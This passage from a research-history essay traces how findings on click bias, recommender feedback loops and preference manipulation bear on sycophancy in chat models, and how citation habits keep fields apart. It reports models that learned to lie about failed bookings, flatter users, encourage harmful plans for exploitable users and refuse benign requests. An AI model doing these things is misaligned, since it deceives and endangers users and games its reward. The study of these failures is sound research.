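In a second phase, with 16 usable recordings, the researchers tested whether students favored the first result only because it was better. They secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked. On the 36 swapped pages where the judges preferred the second result, students clicked only the first result 10 times and only the second 7 times. On the 28 swapped pages where the judges preferred the first result,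 students clicked only the first 15 times and only the second once. Both relevance and position affected clicks, and Joachims and colleagues attributed the effect of position to trust in Google. Only five people saw swapped pages, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the unaltered pages showed the same pattern.

They solved this by reading clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the third counts as better than the second, but the click doesn't show whether either is good. These comparisons agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time, not far below the 90 percent agreement between judges. Swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference.

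RLHF also relies on comparisons, although its annotators normally see both answers and choose deliberately. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot answer instead records a judgment of that answer alone, and the 2005 study warned against interpreting clicks that way.

### Retraining on the system's own influence

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated recommenders that keep learning from behaviour they have already influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived at every step. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that chose at random and an ideal one that had perfect information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

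They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had. If two people each watch ten films and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should often enjoy the same things. They therefore used the overlap under the ideal recommender as the benchmark.

When the researchers trained the recommenders once, overlap rose a little above the ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained them at every step, overlap kept rising, but enjoyment did not rise to match. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced overlap and increased enjoyment.

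In the Atari experiments, fresh labels corrected errors that the agent had exploited, because the label for a clip did not depend on which clips the agent had produced before. That lesson is harder to apply to recommenders, where earlier recommendations influence the fresh data and frequent retraining can strengthen the error.

Chaney and colleagues held users' tastes constant, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind let them change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They represented a user's interest in each item as a number and called the process degenerate if interests could drift without limit from their starting values. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens to a user's interest in any item that the system keeps showing forever. Roughly, it is enough that strong interest has some chance of growing stronger and strong dislike some chance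 of deepening.

In their simulation, each of five recommenders ran for 5,000 steps and chose five items from a pool of 100 at each step. Every response moved the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, up to 0.01. Four of the recommenders soon narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth, which chose items at random, avoided this, though the user's interests still drifted slowly.

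Better prediction distorted users' interests faster. A recommender with perfect knowledge of a user's current interests distorted them faster than two standard learning algorithms that had to explore. The fastest distortion came from a recommender that also knew which interests would grow most quickly. That recommender collected the most clicks in the long run, so an engineer who judged the systems by clicks would have chosen it.

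Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a pool of items that grows at a steady rate, so that no item has to appear indefinitely. But adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests sped up the drift, because it uncovered items that drew the user in faster. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift.

These results come from simulated users, so they show that a feedback loop can distort interests, but not that it usually does. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real echo chambers conflict, and they cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

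### When changing the user pays

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by steering them towards habits that are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive to cause such changes "hidden" if the system does not act on it. They warn that a different learning algorithm or training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive, so a recommender that never manipulated anyone might start doing so after an upgrade.

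Training for long-term engagement is one such upgrade. A recommender trained this way can accept fewer clicks now if its choices will make the user easier to please later, whereas a short-term recommender is trained only to get the next click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation to study this incentive and a penalty to counter it.

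They represented preferences as directions on a circle. Users began near 130 degrees, but they behaved more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, where a recommender could get more engagement from them. To judge whether a change in preferences was acceptable, the researchers asked how engaging the chosen items would have been to two other versions of the same user. One version kept the initial preferences. The other had the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations, which the paper treats as an approximation of natural change. The penalised recommenders trained on the sum of all three scores,

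engagement now + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement now | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender easily got the most engagement by moving users to a part of the circle where they liked things they would not have liked before. With the penalty, it got somewhat less engagement and stayed much closer to the users' own paths. The method resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it penalizes moving the user, rather than the model, away from a starting point.

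The table slightly overstates how well the penalised recommenders did, because they were trained on the same measures used to evaluate them. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have. Still, the experiment illustrates a risk of long-term measures, which people often propose as a cure for clickbait. Measuring satisfaction weeks later can expose choices that users regret, but training a system to maximise a long-term score rewards it for changing users in ways that raise the score.

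### Sycophancy in preference data

Language model researchers use "sycophancy" to mean seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied that they didn't think the answer was right and asked if the assistant was sure. GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42 percent of questions and changed its answer on 32 percent. Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98 percent and changed its answer on 86 percent. Changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. The assistants also praised arguments more warmly when the user claimed to like them, and when a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they used that poet's name in discussing it.

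To find out whether human approval had taught chat models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, though not always the strongest, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. The annotators were chatting with the model themselves, so they were rating answers that might flatter their own views.

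In a separate test on 266 common misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on hard cases. These raters did not hold the misconceptions they were judging. Users who do would probably favor agreement more, so the result may understate the problem with user ratings.

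The evidence that training on these rewards causes sycophancy is more mixed. Flattering feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three types of sycophancy they measured fell. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning started.

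*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at stages from the original next-word predictor to the released assistant. It found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the original models but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. The behaviour seems to come from later training, but that training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference rewards, so human approval may not be the only cause.

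*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy further, examining three proposed types in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the type only 57.8 percent of the time, but the three types were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. Some of that separation could reflect differences between the situations, since each type responded most strongly to different inputs. If the types really are distinct, a penalty that removes one may leave the others in place, and this would be hard to detect from the model's answers.

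Researchers know much less about how people perceive sycophancy directed at them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and object that current research does not evaluate human perception. In research on clicks, by contrast, Joachims and colleagues watched what people looked at before deciding what a click meant.

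### Training on simulated users' ratings

In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested what could happen if a company trained a chat model on its users' ratings. Another language model played the users. In each round, the chat model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and an algorithm called KTO made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it can learn from individual ratings, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, whereas standard RLHF needs pairs of answers to compare. The researchers then repeated the cycle with the new model, applying a recommender system's feedback loop to conversation.

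"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" used user feedback to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and mostly behaved well. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users sought support for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

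Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details and gave harmful answers only to them.

Suppose 98 percent of users rate honest advice 0.6 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the other 2 percent, who are gameable, rate them 0.2 and 0.9. A model that is always honest averages 0.592, and one that always encourages averages 0.116. A model that encourages only the gameable users and is honest with everyone else averages 0.606. That is only 0.014 higher than the always-honest model, so a company watching the average would see almost no change, even though one user in fifty would be getting dangerous advice.

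Standard safeguards did not solve the problem. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the harm before. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to discouraging the trip, which the filter caught less often. Written reasoning was no safeguard either, because a trained model allowed to reason before it answered almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

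The researchers told the study's simulated users what kind of feedback to give, so the study has its own reality gap and cannot show how many real users are gameable. It does show that a model can learn to identify gameable users through ordinary training, even when they are few and nobody intends it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so noticeably that the company withdrew it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

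OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the model was trained on a combination of reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

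An invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 on the main reward and 0.9 on user ratings, while an honest answer scores 0.7 and 0.6. If ratings carry 10 percent of the weight, the honest answer gets the higher combined score, 0.69 to 0.45. If they carry 60 percent, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.64, and the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not give its real weights in either account.

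Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mainly because of its tone and style, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

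The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI says its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An answer that wins approval by flattery will do well in both training and the trial. In 2005, dialogue researchers had criticised a similar weakness in tests with simulated callers. Expert testing was the only part of the process that did not depend on approval from ordinary users or on a fixed set of questions.

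OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and fuller public notes. These changes all concern how the company checks a model, but in its first account, OpenAI also promised a reward that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That addresses the neglect of users' later regret, but Carroll and colleagues had warned in 2022 that training for long-term engagement gives a system an incentive to change its users. Satisfaction is not the same as engagement, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction, so the new reward could either fix the problem or recreate it in another form.

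The two accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI did but weaker evidence of the cause. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. There is also no evidence of a feedback loop that ran for many rounds, so the episode resembles the biased click more than the runaway news app.

### How the recommender research reached chat models

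The clearest link between the two fields is Micah Carroll, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who was first author of the 2022 work on recommenders and joint first author of the 2024 work on chat models. Anca Dragan co-wrote both. Williams and colleagues cite the 2022 paper, along with *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* and a 2023 study of manipulation by recommenders. They observe that companies already train recommenders through repeated deployment or with simulated users, and they expect similar commercial incentives to lead companies to train chat models the same way. They also cite the harm from engagement-driven recommenders as a reason not to train on user ratings at all.

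This language model study does not cite Joachims, Chaney or Jiang and their colleagues. Carroll's 2022 paper cites the Chaney and Jiang papers, so the research on feedback loops reached the study indirectly, through Carroll's earlier work on the subject.

Sharma and colleagues cite no research on recommenders. They thank Carroll for feedback in their acknowledgements, so they probably knew something about the field. They may have thought it irrelevant because their raters were judging answers for a dataset and the models were not yet learning from the public. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions recommenders, but both are company announcements that cite almost no research.

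OpenAI at least had access to this knowledge. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2020 paper on hidden incentives, the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave a feedback loop in online advertising as one of its examples, also had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI or soon joined it.

By April 2025, people could learn of the danger without reading about recommenders. Williams and colleagues had described it in language model terms and gave thumbs-up ratings as an example in their abstract. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and that its research on related issues had not yet become part of the release process. The main barrier in this case seems to have been between research and product releases inside one company. Recommender researchers had long experience of popular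 systems that served people badly, so better contact with them might have made the user trial look less reassuring, but it would not have taught OpenAI's staff much about sycophancy that they did not already know.

### A ranked list and a conversation

Some of the older findings about recommenders depend on the ranked list and do not apply to chat models. A recommender ranks existing items for people who scan a page, whereas a chat model writes one answer to one person, who can question it. The correction for position is unnecessary in a conversation because there is no second result to overlook. A sceptic could cite these differences to argue that chat models have little in common with recommenders.

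Several remedies also transfer badly to chat models. An app can fill one slot with a random story and do little harm, but a chatbot can't safely give a random answer to a medical question. Showing two reasonable answers side by side is a safer form of exploration, and it lets users compare answers, which a thumbs-up doesn't. Jiang and colleagues' growing pool of items gives no protection, since a chat model already produces new text every time and can flatter in all of it. The penalty for shifting preferences would require forecasting how a person's beliefs would have developed without the chatbot, which is much harder than forecasting clicks on a simulated circle.

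But these differences do not make approval a safer reward. A recommender can influence people only by choosing what to show them, while a chat model can also lie about what it has done, as in the booking task, and argue for a course of action. It often has more information about the person too, because people describe their worries and plans to it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. When users give the feedback instead, their messages reveal individual weaknesses that the model can exploit.

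Conversation lets users question an answer, but sycophancy undermines this advantage. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure. Someone who checks a chatbot's advice this way may end up more confident in a worse answer.

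## Vocabulary, venues and citation habits

Carroll could bring recommender research to chat models after working in both areas. People without that experience have to search for the older work, and they need the right terms. Suppose a developer in 2024 notices that a coding model passes its tests by storing the expected answers. A search for "reward hacking" would probably lead to the CoastRunners boat and the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. The most relevant measurements are in a 2015 paper by Qi and colleagues, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, which the search would probably miss because the title contains neither word.

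### Related failures under different names

| Community | Usual term | Typical venues | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and AI safety | Reward hacking, specification gaming | NeurIPS, ICML, the Alignment Forum | A better reward, fresh human labels |
| Program repair | Plausible patch, overfitting patch | ICSE, FSE | Held-out tests, review by hand |
| Text generation | Gaming a metric | ACL, EMNLP | Human ratings, comparison at equal length |
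| Recommender systems | Degenerate feedback loop | RecSys, KDD | Bias correction, randomised exposure |
| Robotics | Reality gap | ICRA, CoRL | Varied simulators, tests on a real robot |

These terms overlap but are not synonyms. A reality gap need not involve exploitation. A feedback loop builds up over many days, whereas a bad patch can pass its tests on the first run. Someone who treated all five terms as equivalent would collect many papers unrelated to reward exploitation.

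The name for a problem may also influence which remedy people try. Smith and colleagues, for example, borrowed the word "overfitting" and its usual check, held-out data, from machine learning. The term "reality gap" directs attention to the simulator, even when the judge is at fault, as it was in Gaia2.

Some of the words are poor search terms even for people who know them. "Overfitting" is so common in machine learning that a search for it would bury the few papers about patches. Text generation researchers never settled on a term. Paulus and colleagues wrote that people could "game" a metric, Google's translation team described a mismatch with human ratings, and Sun and colleagues wrote about comparing summarisers. Papers from the 1990s on simulated robots and aircraft brakes long predate *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed reward hacking as a research problem in 2016.

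### What two keyword lists missed

Specialists mapping AI safety research have also chosen different keywords. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used "specification gaming" but not "reward hacking". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used both terms, along with "Goodhart's law". Neither list contained "overfitting patch", "degenerate feedback loop" or "reality gap". These omissions were reasonable because both teams wanted AI safety research in general, but they show how easily a careful search can miss the older fields.

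Toner and Acharya knew that a keyword search could miss relevant papers, so they combined it with a map that groups papers into clusters by their citations. They first found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers used one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and then samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. This method can find a paper with unfamiliar vocabulary if enough other papers in its cluster use the expected words. It would still miss a program repair paper whose citations all link it to software engineering.

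Three of the eight clusters, with 4,039 papers in total, concerned reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people. All three belonged to research on human-robot interaction. The 2016 survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in a separate cluster about the future of AI, even though several of its authors worked on reward learning. The most cited work in that cluster was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

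The map is only a rough guide to who read what. Toner and Acharya call their study exploratory, and its clusters date from before a major update of the map in August 2021. Relevance was also hard to judge. For one of the reward learning clusters, the estimated share of relevant papers is 81 percent in the main table but 56 percent in the appendix.

### How many fields language researchers cite

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, studied whether natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on text and speech, had become more closed to outside ideas. They took 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of the main NLP conferences, and sorted about 3.1 million of their citations into 23 broad fields. Their diversity index is

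1 − Σ p_f²,

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. If every citation goes to one field, the index is 0. If citations are split equally among four fields, it is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75.

According to the abstract, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the detailed results do not quite support this. There, 0.31 is the value for citations that NLP received from other papers. For citations that NLP papers made, the reported fall is 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, which would leave the index at about 0.40. The reported overall value of 0.57 is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 81.8 percent of NLP's citations went to computer science. Applying the formula to the published shares for the five most cited fields gives about 0.32.

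The trend is much clearer than the index values. Computer science received about 54 percent of NLP's citations in 1990 and 83 percent in 2020. From 1980 to 2020, the average index across all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

The index is of little help with the history of reward exploitation, however, because game playing, evolutionary computation, recommender systems and program repair all belong mostly to computer science. If NLP researchers replaced half of their citations of one another with citations of program repair, the index would hardly change. The findings show that language researchers moved away from linguistics, but show little about whether they read the work on faulty rewards.

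A more relevant measure is the share of NLP papers' citations that go to other NLP papers, which rose from 5 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020. By 2022 it had only reached the average for the 23 fields, so NLP had gone from unusually open to about as inward-looking as other disciplines. Wahle and colleagues suggest that a larger field has more of its own work to cite.

### Whether old work is being forgotten

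Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, asked how far back NLP papers look. They studied 71,568 papers from the same archive. The age of a citation is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one, and they averaged these ages for each paper. To measure diversity among the N papers of a given year, they used 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

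1 − Σ_i Σ_j |a_i − a_j| / (2N²ā),

where a_i is the average citation age in paper i and ā is the mean of those averages.

The index measures how similar the papers' average citation ages are, although Singh and colleagues interpret a high value as a wide spread of citation ages. If there are only two papers, with averages of 2 and 10 years, the index is 0.67. If both papers cite only work from the previous year, both averages are 1 and the index rises to 1, supposedly the greatest possible diversity.

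Their simpler count, the share of citations to work at least ten years old, is more useful. It rose to about 30 percent in 2014, then fell to about 17.5 percent in 2021. For a paper with 40 references, that is a drop from 12 older works to 7. They link the decline to the rise of deep learning, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) replied that the pattern is not limited to language research. They examined about 300,000 papers from 15 fields, posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The table gives the average citation age in years for the four AI subfields.

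| Subfield | 2013 | 2014 | 2022 | Fall, 2013 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 17.6 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 59% |
| Language | 10.9 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 44% |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 30% |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 38% |

Nguyen and Eger describe this fall in citation age as a rough halving. The average fall is 43 percent, partly because the figure for general AI in 2013 was unusually high. Measured from 2014, the average fall is about a third. Citation age fell by only 4 percent on average in four areas of computer science outside AI, and it rose by 4 percent outside computer science.

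They attribute the difference to the pace of research. In their data, the number of language papers grew from 219 in 2013 to 7,133 in 2022, doubling about every two years. When a field grows that fast, about half of its papers are less than two years old, so someone who picked papers to cite at random would cite mostly recent work, even without any prejudice against older research.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagreed. They sampled a database of about 240 million papers and found that many fields, including psychology and the humanities, had started citing old work less. In NLP, citations of work more than ten years old had fallen 12.8 percent from their 2015 peak. To account for the field's growth, they divided average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the trend remained. This control is not convincing, because dividing by a number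 that grows with the field lowers the result even if citation habits stay the same. Their figures for computer science between 2010 and 2020 also show citation age falling as the number of papers rose, with a correlation of −0.54.

Growth is therefore still a good explanation for the trend in AI, although it can't easily explain the humanities. It also fits only some of the missing citations in the history of reward exploitation. An NLP researcher in 2023 might have overlooked the 2011 study of sentence compression because of its age, but Singhal and colleagues also left out studies from 2017 and 2019.

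### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers together, rather than who cites whom. They describe safety as concerned with robustness and future risks, and ethics as concerned with fairness and present harms. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model in turn to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in the author's papers, and analysed the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

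They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations fell within either safety or ethics, but this figure seems to leave out collaborations involving mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the network. Their separate figures are 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. If there were 100 collaborations across the divide, those rates would imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Together that makes 491 of 591, or 83.1 percent, without counting any collaboration that involved a mixed author.

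The divide is still real, because random pairing of safety and ethics authors would put only about half of the collaborations within one group. But the observed share describes only people who publish on one side, so it exaggerates the separation across the whole network. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains linking safety to ethics, but this figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the effect therefore came from the general shape of the network.

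In 2026 a group of social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers. More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network, and people who had worked at several institutions accounted for many of the links. The students chose papers that the community already regarded as important, so the map probably makes the field look more connected than it is.

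None of these studies directly measures how lessons about reward exploitation spread. The twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller examined include none devoted to software engineering, robotics or recommender systems. The studies of citation age do not distinguish a warning about faulty rewards from any other old paper. A direct study would require selecting the early records of each failure, tracing the language model papers that cite them, and checking the purpose of each citation.

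### The fields that met in RLHF

When a method spreads from one field to another, some of the assumptions behind it may go unnoticed. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as drawing on several traditions that defined a good outcome differently.

Philosophy and economics contributed the idea that people have preferences and that numbers can represent them. The history begins with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a 1662 textbook that advised weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that pleasures and pains could be measured. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, those choices can be represented by giving each outcome a single number. Many economists doubt that real choices are that consistent, or that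 different people's preferences can be added together.

Control theory contributed methods for problems with a clear measure of success, such as steering a machine with the least energy. Richard Bellman's equations from the 1950s give the best course of action when the rules of the environment are known and do not change. Reinforcement learning combined these methods with the idea of reward from psychology and the assumption that a higher total reward means better behaviour.

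RLHF applies algorithms designed for well-defined goals to the combined preferences of many people. An engineer who trains a controller to save energy can check the result with a meter, but nobody can measure the quality of a conversation that way. According to Lambert and colleagues, people's preferences also change over time and depend on how the choices are presented. The assumption that more reward means better behaviour is therefore much less safe in RLHF than in control theory, and reward exploitation occurs where that assumption fails.

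This is a history of ideas, so it can't establish what developers believed, though Ziegler and colleagues' KL penalty suggests that they did not fully trust their reward model. The history is more useful for showing which related work was neglected. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is closely related to training a reward model, yet Lambert and colleagues found little mention of it in work on RLHF. They attribute this to RLHF having developed through engineering. Two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, from 2000 and 2004, were among the three most cited works in the reward learning clusters that Toner and Acharya identified. The field was therefore well known among people who studied learning from humans, most of whom worked with robots.

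### Objective mismatch, carried over on purpose

The term "objective mismatch" is a rare example of researchers deliberately taking a warning from one field to another and saying where it came from. It began in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Training favours accurate predictions, but the user wants the agent to perform well. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed that accurate predictions do not guarantee good performance.

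In one experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers took a prediction model that had let the agent earn a reward of 176 and altered its last layer to make the agent perform worse, with a large penalty if the predictions became less accurate. The reward fell to 98, yet the accuracy score improved slightly. The model's error was small on average but came at a moment that mattered for balancing the pole. The researchers then gave more weight in training to situations close to the best course of action. This helped when data were scarce, but it required knowing the best course of action in advance.

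*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied the idea to RLHF. Developers assume that a policy with a higher score from the reward model will be more useful, but reward models match people's choices on only about 60 to 75 percent of comparisons held back from training. RLHF also has three parts that can be mismatched (the reward model, the policy and the tests used to evaluate the finished assistant), whereas the earlier problem had two. The paper gives the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an ordinary computing task, apparently because the wording resembled a request to harm someone.

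Objective mismatch is broader than reward exploitation, because a reward model can be a poor guide even if no policy has exploited its errors. *Lecture 8*, linked to Lambert's RLHF Book, calls the RLHF version "the same mismatch, one level up".

Like the move from Atari to GPT-2, this transfer depended on people. Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra had both co-written the 2020 paper, and both had contributed to a recent survey of the older field's remedies, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). Few of those remedies suited language models, however. For example, the older field could train through a simulator that shows how each small change affects the final result, but Lambert and Calandra considered this less attractive for something as complex as RLHF.

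The warning also came too late to prevent the failure. Gao and colleagues, whom Lambert and Calandra cite, had measured over-optimisation a year earlier. The main contribution of Lambert and Calandra's paper was to connect problems that other researchers had treated separately, including long answers and needless refusals. It also added another term that anyone searching the literature needed to know.

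### The reference lists side by side

The case histories include checks of reference lists for particular older works, which are the nearest thing to a direct test. The table collects these checks. The lists are not a random sample, so they can't give a rate for the whole field, and a single omission proves little.

Of the 14 works on language models in the table, five cite nothing from the older field where the same problem had already appeared. Researchers who had worked on the problem there seem more likely to cite that work, as Michael Pradel, Matias Martinez and Micah Carroll do in their papers. But Tao and colleagues also cite the program repair studies, in a machine learning paper. Singhal and colleagues leave out most of the relevant work on summaries, even though one of them, Greg Durrett, had built a summariser.

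| Later work | Year | Relevant older work it cites | Relevant older work it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Learning from preferences, by Schoenauer and others | Schoenauer's 1999 paper on faulty fitness functions |
| Tobin and colleagues | 2017 | Varied simulators, from 2015 onwards | Jakobi and colleagues, 1995 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 2018 | Evolutionary anecdotes | – |
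| Fu and colleagues | 2018 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Rewards for music, dialogue, translation and summaries | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Evolutionary anecdotes, DeepMind's post, the Atari study | In its related work section, BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, and the GPT-2 paper |
| Singhal and colleagues | 2023 | A 2018 study of translations that were too short | Studies of metrics and length from 2011, 2017 and 2019 |
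| Sharma and colleagues | 2023 | None on recommenders | Research on clicks and feedback loops |
| Williams and colleagues | 2024 | Carroll's 2022 paper, hidden incentives | Joachims, Chaney and Jiang and their colleagues |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 2025 | Both 2015 program repair studies | – |
| Martinez and Franch | 2026 | Both 2015 program repair studies | – |
| Wu and colleagues | 2026 | Both 2015 program repair studies | – |
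| Tao and colleagues | 2026 | Both 2015 program repair studies | – |
| Roth and colleagues, two papers | 2026 | None on program repair | Both 2015 program repair studies |
| Rogero | 2026 | None on program repair | Both 2015 program repair studies |
| Froger and colleagues | 2026 | None on the reality gap or early simulated users | Robotics since 1995, dialogue research from the 2000s |
| Çağatan and Zhao | 2026 | The gridworlds, DeepMind's post, the formal definition | Evolutionary anecdotes, OpenAI's boat race post |

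## Other explanations for the delays

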